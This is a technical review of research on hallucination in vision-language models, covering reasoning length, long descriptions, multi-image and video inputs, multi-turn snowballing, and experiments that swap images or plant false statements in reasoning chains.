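In *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled one chain of up to 2,048 tokens per question and cut the same chain at smaller budgets. Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.8% on image questions without reasoning and over 69.7% with the full budget, though it used only about 400 tokens on average. A very small budget could lower accuracy. DiffusionGemma lost more than 13 points at 128 tokens, perhaps because the chain was cut before the model had worked anything out.

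Reasoning helped little with some questions about motion. When models had to count how many times an action was repeated in a video, the best accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 30.2%. On yes/no questions about collisions and contact between objects, no reasoning model exceeded 58% at any budget, while random guessing would score 50%. On image tasks, reasoning also worsened the Brier scores of 10 of the 13 models. This score measures the accuracy of the probabilities that models assign to their answers, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

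*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that more reasoning improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on two others that used the same kind of picture. Each picture shows an object made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks from two opposite sides. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B reasoning budgets of up to 4,096 tokens and averaged their scores. Accuracy at counting the colours rose from 49.0% without reasoning to 59.2% at 2,048 tokens, then levelled off. Accuracy at counting the blocks fell from 37.4% to 19.8%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing a number between 10 and 15. Accuracy at matching the object to flat projections fell from 51.5% to 45.8%.

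A model can easily count colours by listing them in text, but to count blocks it has to work out how the two views fit together. One long chain kept returning to that problem without solving it. The researchers examined 44 chains that ended in wrong answers and found a misreading of the image in 42. Models often misread the object early, and the extra reasoning then built on that mistake. The comparison with no reasoning is flawed, however, because the reasoning runs also used more detailed prompts.

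Longer reasoning does not always harm perception. The questions in *PerceptionComp* (2026) require several separate observations from a video, and Gemini-2.5-Flash answered them steadily more accurately as its reasoning budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. The extra text may help the model keep track of what it has already seen.

Some experiments meant to vary the length of reasoning barely change it. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), prompts that set budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens produced reasoning chains of nearly the same length. Accuracy hardly changed either, but because the lengths were so similar, this is little evidence about the effect of length.

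These experiments mostly score final answers, so they cannot show whether later claims in a chain are more often false.

### Changing what is left to describe

Zheng and colleagues asked whether models hallucinate late in a description because the text is long or because they have run out of real things to mention. They gave each object a position score, its place in the response divided by the response's length. In three models (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat), invented objects became more common towards the end. Most of their analysis used 500 photographs from the COCO dataset.

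*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* then reports two tests that changed the context. One cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area. The other added two sentences describing the image to the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes moved hallucinations earlier in the response. The tests used only 50 of the photographs because people had to re-annotate the cropped images by hand, according to the paper's supplement.

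Suppose the prompt for the earlier baseball photograph already mentions the batter and the catcher. The umpire is one of the few things left to describe, so a model that has to keep going may soon mention a ball that isn't there. Cropping the picture to the batter would also leave less to describe, but without adding any text, so it is better evidence that length isn't the only cause of hallucination. However, cropping also cuts objects in half and removes useful surroundings, which could cause errors by making the picture harder to read.

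Zheng and colleagues attribute the results to two pressures on the model, which they call coherence and completeness. Coherence means that each sentence should fit the previous ones without repeating them. The model has to keep attending to the parts of the image it has already described while also finding new ones, and they argue that this conflict scatters its attention. As evidence, they compared the model's attention patterns over the image for pairs of objects in the same description. The patterns were more alike for two hallucinated objects than for two real ones, as if the model were attending to the same uninformative areas each time.

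Completeness means that a description should seem full and finished. When the model has too few recognised objects left, it fills the gap with likely ones. To test this, Zheng and colleagues put zero, one or two true sentences about the image into prompts that were always four sentences long. The more the prompt described, the earlier the hallucinations appeared. Their earlier position alone does not show that the share of false claims rose, because the added sentences also state some of the true claims the model would otherwise have made first.

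They also gave each model five different prompts for the same image. Only about 30% of the mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared in just one of the five responses. The rest were of objects that recurred, which suggests that the scene itself leads models to invent particular objects. Recurring objects are counted each time they appear, so the share of distinct invented objects that appeared only once must be higher, between 46% and 68%.

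### Using the account to predict hallucinations

If these pressures cause hallucinations, researchers should be able to provoke them deliberately and use the results to predict errors. Zheng and colleagues built a method called HalTrapper to test this. It first provokes hallucinations in two ways. After the model finishes a description, HalTrapper replaces the end marker with "There is also", which forces the model to name another object. It then flags earlier objects with an attention pattern similar to the new object's as suspected hallucinations. Separately, HalTrapper asks the model to imagine what lies outside the frame in eight directions and give reasons. It also flags objects that the model imagines more often than it cites as visible evidence.

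Attention similarity identified invented objects better than position did. In pairs of one invented and one real object mentioned by LLaVA-1.5, ranking by position put the invented one as more suspicious 71% of the time, compared with 82% for attention similarity. For MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL-Chat, attention similarity raised the figure from about 71% to about 76%. The imagination technique reached 78% for LLaVA-1.5 and 81% for Qwen-VL-Chat, but only 61% for MiniGPT-4, which follows instructions less well.

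HalTrapper then makes the suspects less likely to appear. For each next token, the model computes scores twice, once normally and once with the list of suspects *c* placed after the image, and combines them:

$$\text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_i \mid v, x, y_{<i}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_i \mid v, c, x, y_{<i})\big]$$

The logits are the raw scores, which softmax turns into probabilities, and α is 1 here (unrelated to the α used in steering). If "ball" scores 3 normally and 5 when the list contains it, its new score is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. A word that scores 3 both times stays at 3.

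In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of COCO images, the share with an invented object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, and the share of object mentions that were false fell from 14.6% to 11.9%. The average length barely changed, from 100.8 to 100.0, and the descriptions included almost as many of the real objects as before. The method therefore did not work by making the model say less. On AMBER, the improvement was smaller for the two newer models:

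| Model | False object mentions (%) | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Objects covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 11.2 → 8.0 | 47.9 → 36.3 | 50.2 → 51.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.6 → 5.6 | 50.3 → 46.1 | 71.8 → 70.9 |
| Janus-Pro | 6.3 → 5.4 | 37.5 → 32.7 | 65.6 → 66.5 |

Zheng and colleagues take this success as further support for their account. It shows that many hallucinations are predictable from the image, but any explanation based on language priors would predict that too. Penalising the predictable hallucinations should also help whatever their cause.

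### Length or the need to say something new

Other methods also reduce hallucination without shortening the text. *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* (2026) presents a training method that cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with an invented object from 46.3% to 5.1%. The paper reports that responses stayed about as long as the base model's. In *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025), a trained version of LLaVA-NeXT hallucinated less at 80% of the maximum response length than the original did at 40%. Hallucination still increased with length after this training, but more slowly. A long text can therefore contain few errors, though length may still add to the risk.

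In ordinary descriptions, length is hard to separate from the need to add new material, because models usually mention the obvious objects first. A better test would compare long descriptions in which the model may repeat itself with short ones in which it must keep adding objects. In an example from Zheng and colleagues that comes close to this test, LLaVA-1.5 described a marina and invented "a few people". With PAI, a method that increases attention to the image, the model repeated that boats were docked in the harbour and mentioned no people. This fits the idea that models invent objects because they need to say something new, although the extra attention to the image could also explain why the people disappeared.

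It is unclear whether the strongest current models also start inventing objects when they run out of real ones to describe. The three models in the cropping and prompting tests date from 2023, and the newer experiments described above vary the reasoning budget rather than how much is left to describe.

The account also fits some reasoning chains better than others. Counting cats by listing them can lead a model to look for one more, much as writing a description does. But counting blocks from two views doesn't require new objects, and a model's accuracy on that task still fell by almost half when it reasoned at length. An early misreading that the model never corrected is a more likely cause there than running out of things to describe.

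## Tests with long inputs: many images, long videos and conversations

Models often hallucinate more when the input is longer, but other things usually change too. If a question covers every image in a set, a larger set gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Longer videos tend to contain more events, and later questions in a conversation may be harder. Few studies lengthen the input while keeping the question and the evidence for it the same.

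### Several images at once

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MIHBench*, asked models whether an object appears in every image of a set. For one model, Mantis, they varied the set from two to six images, with 800 questions at each size. Performance generally fell as the sets grew, though not at every step. When the right answer was no, the image without the object always came last, so in larger sets it came later and made up a smaller share of the images. In a related test of whether every image showed the same object, Mantis did worse when the odd image came later or when there were more of the other images. The position and share of the image without the object may therefore explain part of the decline.

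Most of Mantis's errors also came from missing objects that were present, rather than inventing absent ones. When all three images contained the object, it wrongly answered no 68% of the time. When at least one image lacked the object, it wrongly answered yes only about 4% of the time.

Some errors appear only when a model compares images. In one example, a model looked at two pictures separately. It correctly found no traffic lights in the first but wrongly found two in the second. When asked to compare the pictures, it said the first had one traffic light. The model may have attributed a detail to the wrong image or guessed.

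Li, Chen and colleagues suspect that models give some images too little attention. They tested a correction that spreads attention more evenly between images. It raised accuracy on the three-image questions by only 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points across four models.

### Details from the wrong moment

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, concludes that longer videos worsen several kinds of error. One is connecting a detail to the wrong moment, which can happen even when a model recognises everything in the video correctly.

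In *ELV-Halluc*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a test for this error using 200 YouTube videos, averaging 11 minutes, that each contain several separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast. They replaced one detail in a true caption with either something from another event in the same video or something that appears nowhere in it. A model scores a point only if it accepts the true caption and rejects the altered one.

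The supplement to the conference version, *ELV-Halluc* (2026), gives an example from a tennis video in which Novak Djokovic plays a point against Stefanos Tsitsipas. All five models shown accepted a caption that replaced Tsitsipas with Roberto Carballes Baena, who plays in another part of the video. Only one accepted a caption that named Rafael Nadal, who isn't in the video.

Lu and colleagues use the difference between the two kinds of caption to estimate the share of errors that come from mixing up events:

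$$\text{SAH ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{in}}}{1 - A_{\text{in}}}$$

SAH stands for "semantic aggregation hallucination", the paper's name for this error. *A*<sub>in</sub> is accuracy when the false detail comes from elsewhere in the video, and *A*<sub>out</sub> is accuracy when it comes from outside the video. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 14.4% and 22.0%, which gives a ratio of about 9%. By this estimate, more than nine-tenths of its errors had other causes.

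The estimate assumes that both kinds of false detail are equally plausible, but sometimes they are not. For a news item about car tariffs, the false detail from the same video was footage of Donald Trump's inauguration, while the one from outside the video was fields of sunflowers. A model could reject the sunflowers without watching the video. Most models also scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often gave the same answer to both captions.

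In the four models examined, the ratio rose with the number of events but had no consistent relation to video length. The problem was worst for visual details such as colours, which change quickly from one event to the next. Both results suggest that models confuse similar events rather than simply losing track over time. In the supplement, models with lower ratios tend to be better at finding when something happens in a video (a correlation of 0.74), while general video understanding hardly predicts the ratio (0.10).

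Sampling more frames from the same video generally raised overall accuracy, but in most models it also raised the ratio, perhaps only because other errors became rarer.

Models also mix up unrelated parts of a video. Chew, Honcharenko and colleagues (2026), in *Pop-Up Distractions Reveal Bag-of-Events Behavior in Video Large Language Models*, inserted short advertisements into long videos. For example, they added a McDonald's advertisement to a documentary about the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, then asked models whether Tyson was having McDonald's. A control question was about ramen, which appears nowhere in the video. On average, 11 open models wrongly answered yes to 26% of the questions about advertised items and 12% of the control questions. For real YouTube videos with sponsored segments, the figures were 30% and 12%.

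The table shows results for the inserted advertisements. The last column gives the share of questions about real events that the model wrongly answered "no".

| Model | Yes to advertised item (%) | Yes to absent item (%) | No to real event (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 62.8 | 40.9 | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.8 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5, working as an agent | 5.1 | 2.4 | 15.7 |
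| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.5 | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5 | 2.0 | 9.8 |

The advertisement made no difference to Qwen3-VL-8B and little to Gemma 4. But the models it misled least also denied real events more often, so their success may come partly from a tendency to say no. People made no mistakes on a sample of these questions. The test may exaggerate the problem for models that accept few frames, because at least a quarter of their frames came from the advertisement.

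### Actions that no frame shows

Video models usually receive a sample of frames and have to infer what happened in between. *Mitigating Behavioral Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models for Sequential Images* (You, Yao et al., 2025) gives an example in which a child stands at a sink with dish soap and a sponge. LLaVA-OneVision wrote that the child "washes the white bowl", which would be a natural next step, but the frames only show the bowl sitting on the table.

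Adding frames helps up to a point, as expected if missing frames cause these errors. On *MoHallBench* (2026), a benchmark for false claims about motion, Qwen3-VL-8B improved as the number of frames rose from 2 to 16, then levelled off. On multiple-choice questions, the extra frames made the model less likely to decline to answer, but it chose the most tempting false option, a plausible but incorrect action, about as often as before.

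You et al. found more hallucination with longer videos and with denser sampling, comparing one, two and three frames per second. They measured the share of responses that contained a hallucination, which, like CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, can rise because a model writes more. A longer or more densely sampled video may give it more to write about. The short and long videos were also different videos, so they may have differed in more than length.

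Extra frames can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to perception. *Beneath the Scores* (2026) reports results on VideoHallucer, which pairs questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no. As the frame count rose from 16 to 64, the overall score of Video-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 81% to 64% on one set and from 56% to 41% on the other. Its accuracy on questions about relations between objects fell from about 70% to about 5% on both sets. A model that always said yes would fail only one set, and random guessing would score 50% on both, so Video-R1 was probably failing to give a usable answer. VideoMind, another model, improved from 75% to 79% on the first set.

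### Errors carried into later turns

In a conversation, a model may base later answers on a mistake in one of its earlier answers. Researchers call this hallucination snowballing. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) simulated conversations that already contained a false statement about the image, and found that models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters often gave wrong answers based on that statement.

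*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six turns and tested 11 models on 2,000 conversations. The user asks about basic facts in turn 1, such as what an object is, and about finer details in turn 2. In turn 3, the user asks a question that assumes something false, such as why a nonexistent object is running. Turns 4 and 5 build on the false detail, and in turn 6 the user tells the model to look closely at the image again. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

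| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4 | 31.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.7 | 34.0 | 51.5 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3 | 35.0 | 51.0 | 24.3 | 10.6 | 74.4 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0 | 39.0 | 46.7 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 77.8 |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 62.6 | 78.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 61.3 | 59.5 | 65.2 | 76.4 |

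Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected the false assumption when it first appeared but accepted it when later questions presupposed it. Kimi K2.5 was as accurate at turn 5 as at turn 1, so snowballing is not inevitable. The recovery at turn 6 suggests that the models could still use the image, although an instruction to look again is also a hint that something was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy at turn 2 to interference from the conversation, but it could reflect harder questions instead. The drop was similar in models that later resisted the false assumption and in models that did not. When the researchers removed one of the first two turns, the later collapse came one turn earlier, so it seems to depend on the false assumption rather than the number of turns.

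*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. An automated examiner asked models a series of questions about one image, and the models answered with or without access to the earlier turns. At each turn, the researchers measured the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image's annotations. Without the history, this share stayed between 21% and 25% after the opening turns. With the history, it started near 26%, rose to 30–32% in the first third of the conversation and then levelled off at around 30%.

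Both the number and the share of false claims rose. The absolute rates are probably too high, because annotations never list every object. Some questions were also deliberately misleading, but removing them did not lower the share of false mentions in a separate test (22% with them, 24% without). Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that attention to the image weakens as the conversation grows, but this alone does not easily explain why the share stopped rising while the text kept getting longer.

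Another possible explanation is the content of the history. Models that could see their earlier answers tended to repeat and elaborate on them, and they covered less of the image. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments on long descriptions, by contrast, models seemed to invent objects because they had to find something new to mention. Conversations may therefore produce false claims in a different way, by giving models earlier false claims to build on.

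A model can repeat an error without copying it from its earlier answer. *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) describes a case in which LLaVA-1.5 used FastV, a method that discards image tokens to save computation. The model swapped the text on two street signs and made the same mistake in the next turn. Both turns used the same reduced set of image tokens, so the model could have misread the signs again even if its first answer had not been in the conversation.

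Conversation history can also help, because earlier turns can contain useful information as well as mistakes. *MultiVerse* (2025) tested 18 models on 647 conversations averaging four turns and found that smaller or weaker models performed significantly better when given the full dialogue. It scored overall success on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, rather than hallucination.

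### Organising the input

If models fail because a long input is poorly organised, numbering the images, marking each frame with its time or adding an index should reduce their errors. The most direct way to test this would be to give the same model the same material and questions with and without this structure, but none of the experiments above made this comparison.

Lu and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2-VL that differed in position encoding, the numerical signal that tells a model where each token belongs in the sequence. VideoRoPE, an encoding designed for video, had the lowest SAH ratio, at 0.9% compared with 1.8% for the standard encoding. But all four versions scored close to zero on the benchmark. Of 1,600 caption pairs with a detail from another event in the video, VideoRoPE got 19 right and the standard encoding 15. On the pairs with a detail from outside the video,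 VideoRoPE got 33 right and the standard encoding 44. Most of the improvement in the ratio therefore came from VideoRoPE doing worse on the outside details.

Training has produced clearer gains. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer true captions over captions with a detail from another event in the video, which lowered its SAH ratio from 8.3% to 6.0% and slightly raised its accuracy. When the false captions instead used details from outside the video, the ratio rose to 8.6%. *EVA* (2026) reports a ratio of 5% for a video agent trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Neither result shows how better-organised input would affect a model without further training.

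The *ELV-Halluc* questions show why timestamps could help. Each caption begins with a time range, such as 01:46 to 02:19, but the prompt for GPT-4o gave only the number of frames and the length of the video. To check a caption, GPT-4o had to work out which of 50 frames fell within that range. Printing the time beside each frame would remove that step without adding visual evidence. Running notes would be riskier, because the model would reread a false note at every later step, much as it rereads a false answer in a conversation.

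## Experiments that change the image or plant a false statement

Changing the image or planting a false statement can show whether a model's statements about an image come from the image, which accuracy scores do not show. If the claim "there is a ball in front of the plate" rests on the photograph, it should disappear when someone replaces the photograph with a blank one. If the claim is false and someone writes it into the model's reasoning chain, the model should be able to correct it, because the photograph is still in the context. Open models often fail both tests, and asking for a reasoning chain can make them do worse on the first.

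### Questions about a blank image

Kancheti and colleagues replaced every image in their 13 spatial benchmarks with a plain grey one of the same size. Their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then scored 38.6%, about the same as random guessing. Seven of the eight reasoning models built on it scored between 41% and 45%, so they could guess some answers from the wording alone. Vision-G1 scored highest, and it was the only reasoning model that had beaten the base model's direct answers on the real images. The real images raised the base model's score by 24 points but Vision-G1's by only 19, so Vision-G1's small lead may come from better guessing.

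The researchers then added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was now the right answer to every question.

| Model | Chose "cannot determine" (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct answer | 76.4 |
| VL-Rethinker | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a chain | 43.4 |
| ThinkLite | 36.0 |
| ViGoRL | 31.0 |
| Vision-G1 | 25.3 |
| TreeVGR | 11.4 |
| R1-OneVision | 11.2 |
| Vision-R1 | 7.3 |
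| GThinker | 5.6 |

The two rows for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are the most informative because they come from the same model. Asking it for a reasoning chain lowered its score by 33 points. Most of the reasoning models did even worse, but that may have a different cause, since reinforcement learning usually rewards correct answers to answerable questions and could teach a model never to decline to answer.

The score counts answer choices rather than false claims, and a model could recognise that the image was blank and still guess. But some models did invent content. When asked where a cave was in relation to some trees in an entirely grey image, ViGoRL, which writes coordinates in its reasoning chains, stated that the cave entrance was "clearly situated at the bottom of the image". It placed the entrance first at (300, 450) and later at (250, 550). A language prior could have supplied the answer, since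 caves are usually lower than treetops. Because a model can invent coordinates as easily as words, including them doesn't prove that it used the image.

A wrong image is a subtler test than a blank one. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 medical questions, asking each question once with the right image, once with a grey one and once with an image from another question. One version had no medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, one on medical text and the other on medical images with text.

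| Medical training | Accuracy with the right image (%) | Answer changed with a wrong image (%) | Response made a visual claim (%) | Visual claim, but same answer with a wrong image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 48.2 | 68 | 38 |
| Text | 56.2 | 50.0 | 74 | 40 |
| Images and text | 58.8 | 39.8 | 70 | 43 |

Zafar and colleagues call the last column "hallucinated visual reasoning", but it does not measure whether the models' claims are false. The researchers checked that by hand, and only for 50 wrong answers per model. The correct answer can be "yes" for two different scans, and a model may describe each of them correctly. It may also make a true observation but base its answer on the wording of the question. The column therefore measures how often a model cited visual evidence but kept the same answer, rather than the rate of visual hallucination. Medical training also explains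 little of the result, since the version without it was already at 38%.

On PMC-VQA, one of the four benchmarks, learning from images raised accuracy from 50% to 57% when the model saw the right image, and from 25% to 44% when it saw a wrong one. Much of what the model learned apparently did not depend on seeing the right image, although this comparison covers only 100 questions.

In one example, the models were asked whether a liver was normal, but the image was a chest X-ray instead of an abdominal scan. The version trained on text wrote that such an X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, then answered that the liver looked normal. The version trained on images declined to judge, even though it had the lowest rate of changed answers overall. A low rate therefore does not mean that a model always ignores the image.

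### Swapping the image partway through

Reasoning models often write sentences such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models actually look again. They built 800 pairs of nearly identical images, mostly diagrams and charts from mathematics and science benchmarks. The two images in each pair differ in a detail that changes the answer. A model reasons about one image and reaches an answer. The researchers then add a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replace the image with the other one in the pair, and let the model continue. A model that looks again should give the answer for the new image.

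All 15 open models did much worse than usual. In a second version of the test, a user asked the model in a new turn to check the image again. The table gives accuracy for the non-reasoning and reasoning variants of the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models tested.

| Model | Without a swap (%) | Swap, then the model's own "let me check" (%) | Swap, then a user's request to check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
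| Qwen3-VL-8B, non-reasoning | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, non-reasoning | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The paper describes reasoning models as nearly three times as vulnerable as non-reasoning ones. That holds for the larger Qwen3-VL models, but in the ERNIE-4.5-VL family the reasoning model lost 60 points and the non-reasoning model lost 34. The paper reports that larger models often lose more, but they start from higher scores. After the swap, the two reasoning models in the table had about the same accuracy.

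The last column shows that the largest model could read the new image. Shi and colleagues conclude that a user's instruction redirects the model's attention, while the model's own sentence does not. But a reasoning model also starts a new chain of reasoning when the user speaks, which may account for some of the recovery.

The largest reasoning model's accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the first chain, from 88.8% with none of it to 34.1%. This is weak evidence about length itself, because a longer excerpt also contains more statements about the old image and comes closer to the old answer.

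The inserted sentence does not seem to be the problem. Models wrote similar sentences themselves in 87% to 97% of their chains, although the non-reasoning models needed a prompt to do so. Accuracy was about the same or lower when the image was swapped at those sentences instead of at the inserted one.

A more basic limitation is that images do not change during an ordinary answer, so an earlier observation normally still holds and a model loses nothing by relying on it. The experiment shows that "let me check the image again" is poor evidence that the model looked again, but it cannot show that the first look was careless. Planting a false statement avoids this problem because the image stays the same.

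### Planting a false statement

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, put one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning chain and let the model continue. In one item, a tennis player wears black shorts, the question is what colour the shorts are, and the chain begins "The tennis player's shorts are blue."

The benchmark has 3,000 items. A thousand are questions about photographs of everyday scenes, mostly on the colour, material or state of an object. Another thousand are about charts, and the false sentence misstates one plotted value. The rest are mathematics problems that the model sees only as an image of a printed page, and the false sentence misstates one quantity. In each case the false sentence leads to a specific wrong answer. The ten models are open reasoning models with 7 billion to 35 billion parameters.

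Each model answered every question four times: with nothing inserted, with a true sentence, with the false one, and with a neutral one ("Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question."). Lyu and colleagues kept only the questions the model got right both with nothing inserted and with the true sentence, so a failure on these questions is unlikely to mean the model cannot read the image. They call it recovery when the model still gives the right answer after the false sentence, and adoption when it gives the answer the false sentence implies.

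| Average of ten models | Everyday scenes (%) | Charts (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer after the neutral sentence | 94.3 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Right answer after the false sentence (recovery) | 49.8 | 69.1 | 77.6 |
| Adoption of the false sentence | 46.0 | 19.8 | 14.3 |

With the neutral sentence, accuracy falls by about 6 points on everyday scenes, because someone else wrote the start of the model's chain or because a second attempt happened to go differently. The false content therefore accounts for most of the fall to 50%.

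Recovery rates varied widely around the average. Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of the everyday scenes and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models did not always do better. Recovery rose from 14% at 2 billion parameters to 37% at 4 billion, was still 37% at 9 billion, and reached 50% at 35 billion.

Uncertainty about the image does not explain the failures, because models recovered only 47.5% of the time even on questions where they had originally given the right answer a probability of at least 99%.

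### Checking against text and checking against an image

The low recovery rate could mean that models rely on whatever is in their chain, or that they have more trouble checking it against an image than against text. To distinguish these explanations, Lyu and colleagues replaced each image with text containing the same fact. They turned photographs into written descriptions, charts into data tables, and mathematics problems into ordinary text. On questions the models could answer in both forms, average recovery rose from 50% to 86% for everyday scenes, from 69% to 79% for charts, and from 78% to 87% for mathematics.

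One photograph shows a boy on a skateboard, and the planted sentence falsely describes him as having long hair. InternVL3.5-8B accepted the false statement when given the photograph. When given the description, it pointed out that the text mentioned a "short-haired blond skateboarder" and changed its answer.

The gap for everyday scenes is probably a little too large. The descriptions came from a writer who had not seen the questions, and 110 of the 500 sampled left out the relevant fact. The researchers added it to each of these in an extra clause, which made it easy to find. The gap was 49 points for those descriptions and 31 points for the rest, and 31 is the fairer estimate. Even so, the models had answered all these questions correctly from the image, so most of them seem to be worse at checking against an image than at answering from one.

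Qwen3.6-35B is an exception. It recovered on 59% of everyday scenes when given the image and 52% when given a text description. With the skateboarder's photograph, it located the hair by coordinates and answered correctly, but with the description it ended its reasoning right after the false sentence.

The researchers suggest that models recover more often on charts and mathematics because a wrong number conflicts with what is printed and produces an odd result, whereas blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. Another possible reason is that the false sentence directly answers a question about colour, while a longer problem leads the model to check the image again. The chart results count against this second reason, because models recovered more often when the false value was itself the answer (74%) than when they had to use it in a calculation (68%).

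### Wording and position

Models were more likely to accept the false sentence when it began "Looking at the image". This wording lowered recovery in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and subject, by an average of about 12 points for everyday scenes, 8 for charts and 24 for mathematics. Models seem less likely to check the image again once the chain contains a claim to have looked at it. In a structured format, a field labelled as an observation makes a similar claim and might have the same effect, but the study did not test such a field.

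Presenting the false sentence as a condition given in the problem had mixed effects. On everyday scenes, it lowered InternVL3.5-8B's recovery by 40 points and raised Kimi-VL's by 38.

Moving the false sentence from the chain to the user's prompt also affected models in opposite ways. On everyday scenes, recovery rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL and from 15% to 62% for ERNIE-4.5-VL, but fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B, the best model at correcting its own chain. How well a model handles a user's false assumption, as in the *MM-Snowball* conversations, therefore does not reliably predict how well it handles a false statement in its own reasoning.

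### What happens in the chain

Models that adopted the false sentence almost never questioned it. Two other AI models, Claude and Gemini, read a sample of 3,000 chains. By their counts, only 2% to 7% of the chains that ended in the implied wrong answer mentioned a conflict with the image. Most of the chains that recovered used the right fact without mentioning the false sentence, and only 21% to 26% corrected it openly, so a search for explicit corrections would miss most recoveries.

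One possible explanation is that the false sentence makes a model stop attending to the image. To test this, Lyu and colleagues ran recorded chains back through four of the models and measured visual attention over the first 100 tokens after the false sentence. They compared recovered and adopted chains for each model in each subject, which gave 12 comparisons. Nine showed no clear difference, and in the other three the recovered chains had 30% to 36% more visual attention.

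Within the photograph, MiMo-VL-7B's attention was almost four times as dense on the object in question as on the rest of the image, whether or not the model recovered. In InternVL3.5-8B, it was 3.1 times as dense in recovered chains and 1.5 times as dense in adopted ones. Weaker attention to the object may therefore contribute to some models' failures, but a model can attend to black shorts and still answer that they are blue.

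### Three remedies

The first remedy was to strengthen attention to the image while the model writes. Lyu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B, which changed recovery by −2.7 to +4.7 points. The gains were larger in Shi and colleagues' image-swap test, where doubling attention to the image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 7.9 points in the non-reasoning variant and 18.2 points in the reasoning variant.

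The two results are less contradictory than they look. Shi's group doubled the attention weights themselves in every layer. Lyu's group doubled the raw scores from which the model computes those weights, and only in the middle layers. Doubling a negative score can lower the weight. The two groups also used different models, and swapping the image leaves a model with a whole reasoning chain about another image to overcome, rather than one false sentence.

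The second remedy was to add "Let me check this condition against the image." right after the planted sentence. Recovery on everyday scenes rose in all ten models, by 2 to 15 points. On charts it rose by 30 points for ERNIE-4.5-VL but fell by 15 for Qwen3.6-35B. The reminder also caused errors when the planted sentence was true. Qwen3.6-35B answered only 80% of the chart questions correctly, although the test included only questions it had got right without the reminder. In one case it checked the true sentence against the chart and gave "True" as its final answer, instead of the difference the question asked for.

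In the image-swap test, a similar reminder did little to make the model look at the image again. That reminder followed a complete reasoning chain, whereas the one here followed a single sentence. A reminder may work better before the model has reasoned much from the mistake, but neither study varied only the timing of the reminder.

The third remedy, further training, worked best. The researchers trained InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B on chains that start with a false sentence, check it against the image and reach the right answer. For comparison, they trained separate copies on the same questions with chains that start with a true sentence. The table shows recovery on questions not used in training.

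| Model and planted sentence | Before training (%) | Trained on true sentences (%) | Trained on corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, plain | 61.1 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, "Looking at the image" | 43.8 | 63.9 | 87.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, plain | 70.3 | 58.8 | 85.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, "Looking at the image" | 54.8 | 57.2 | 82.8 |

The training used only plain sentences, so the models did not just memorise one wording. They also had not learned to reject every planted opening sentence, since they kept more than 93% of their correct answers when that sentence was true.

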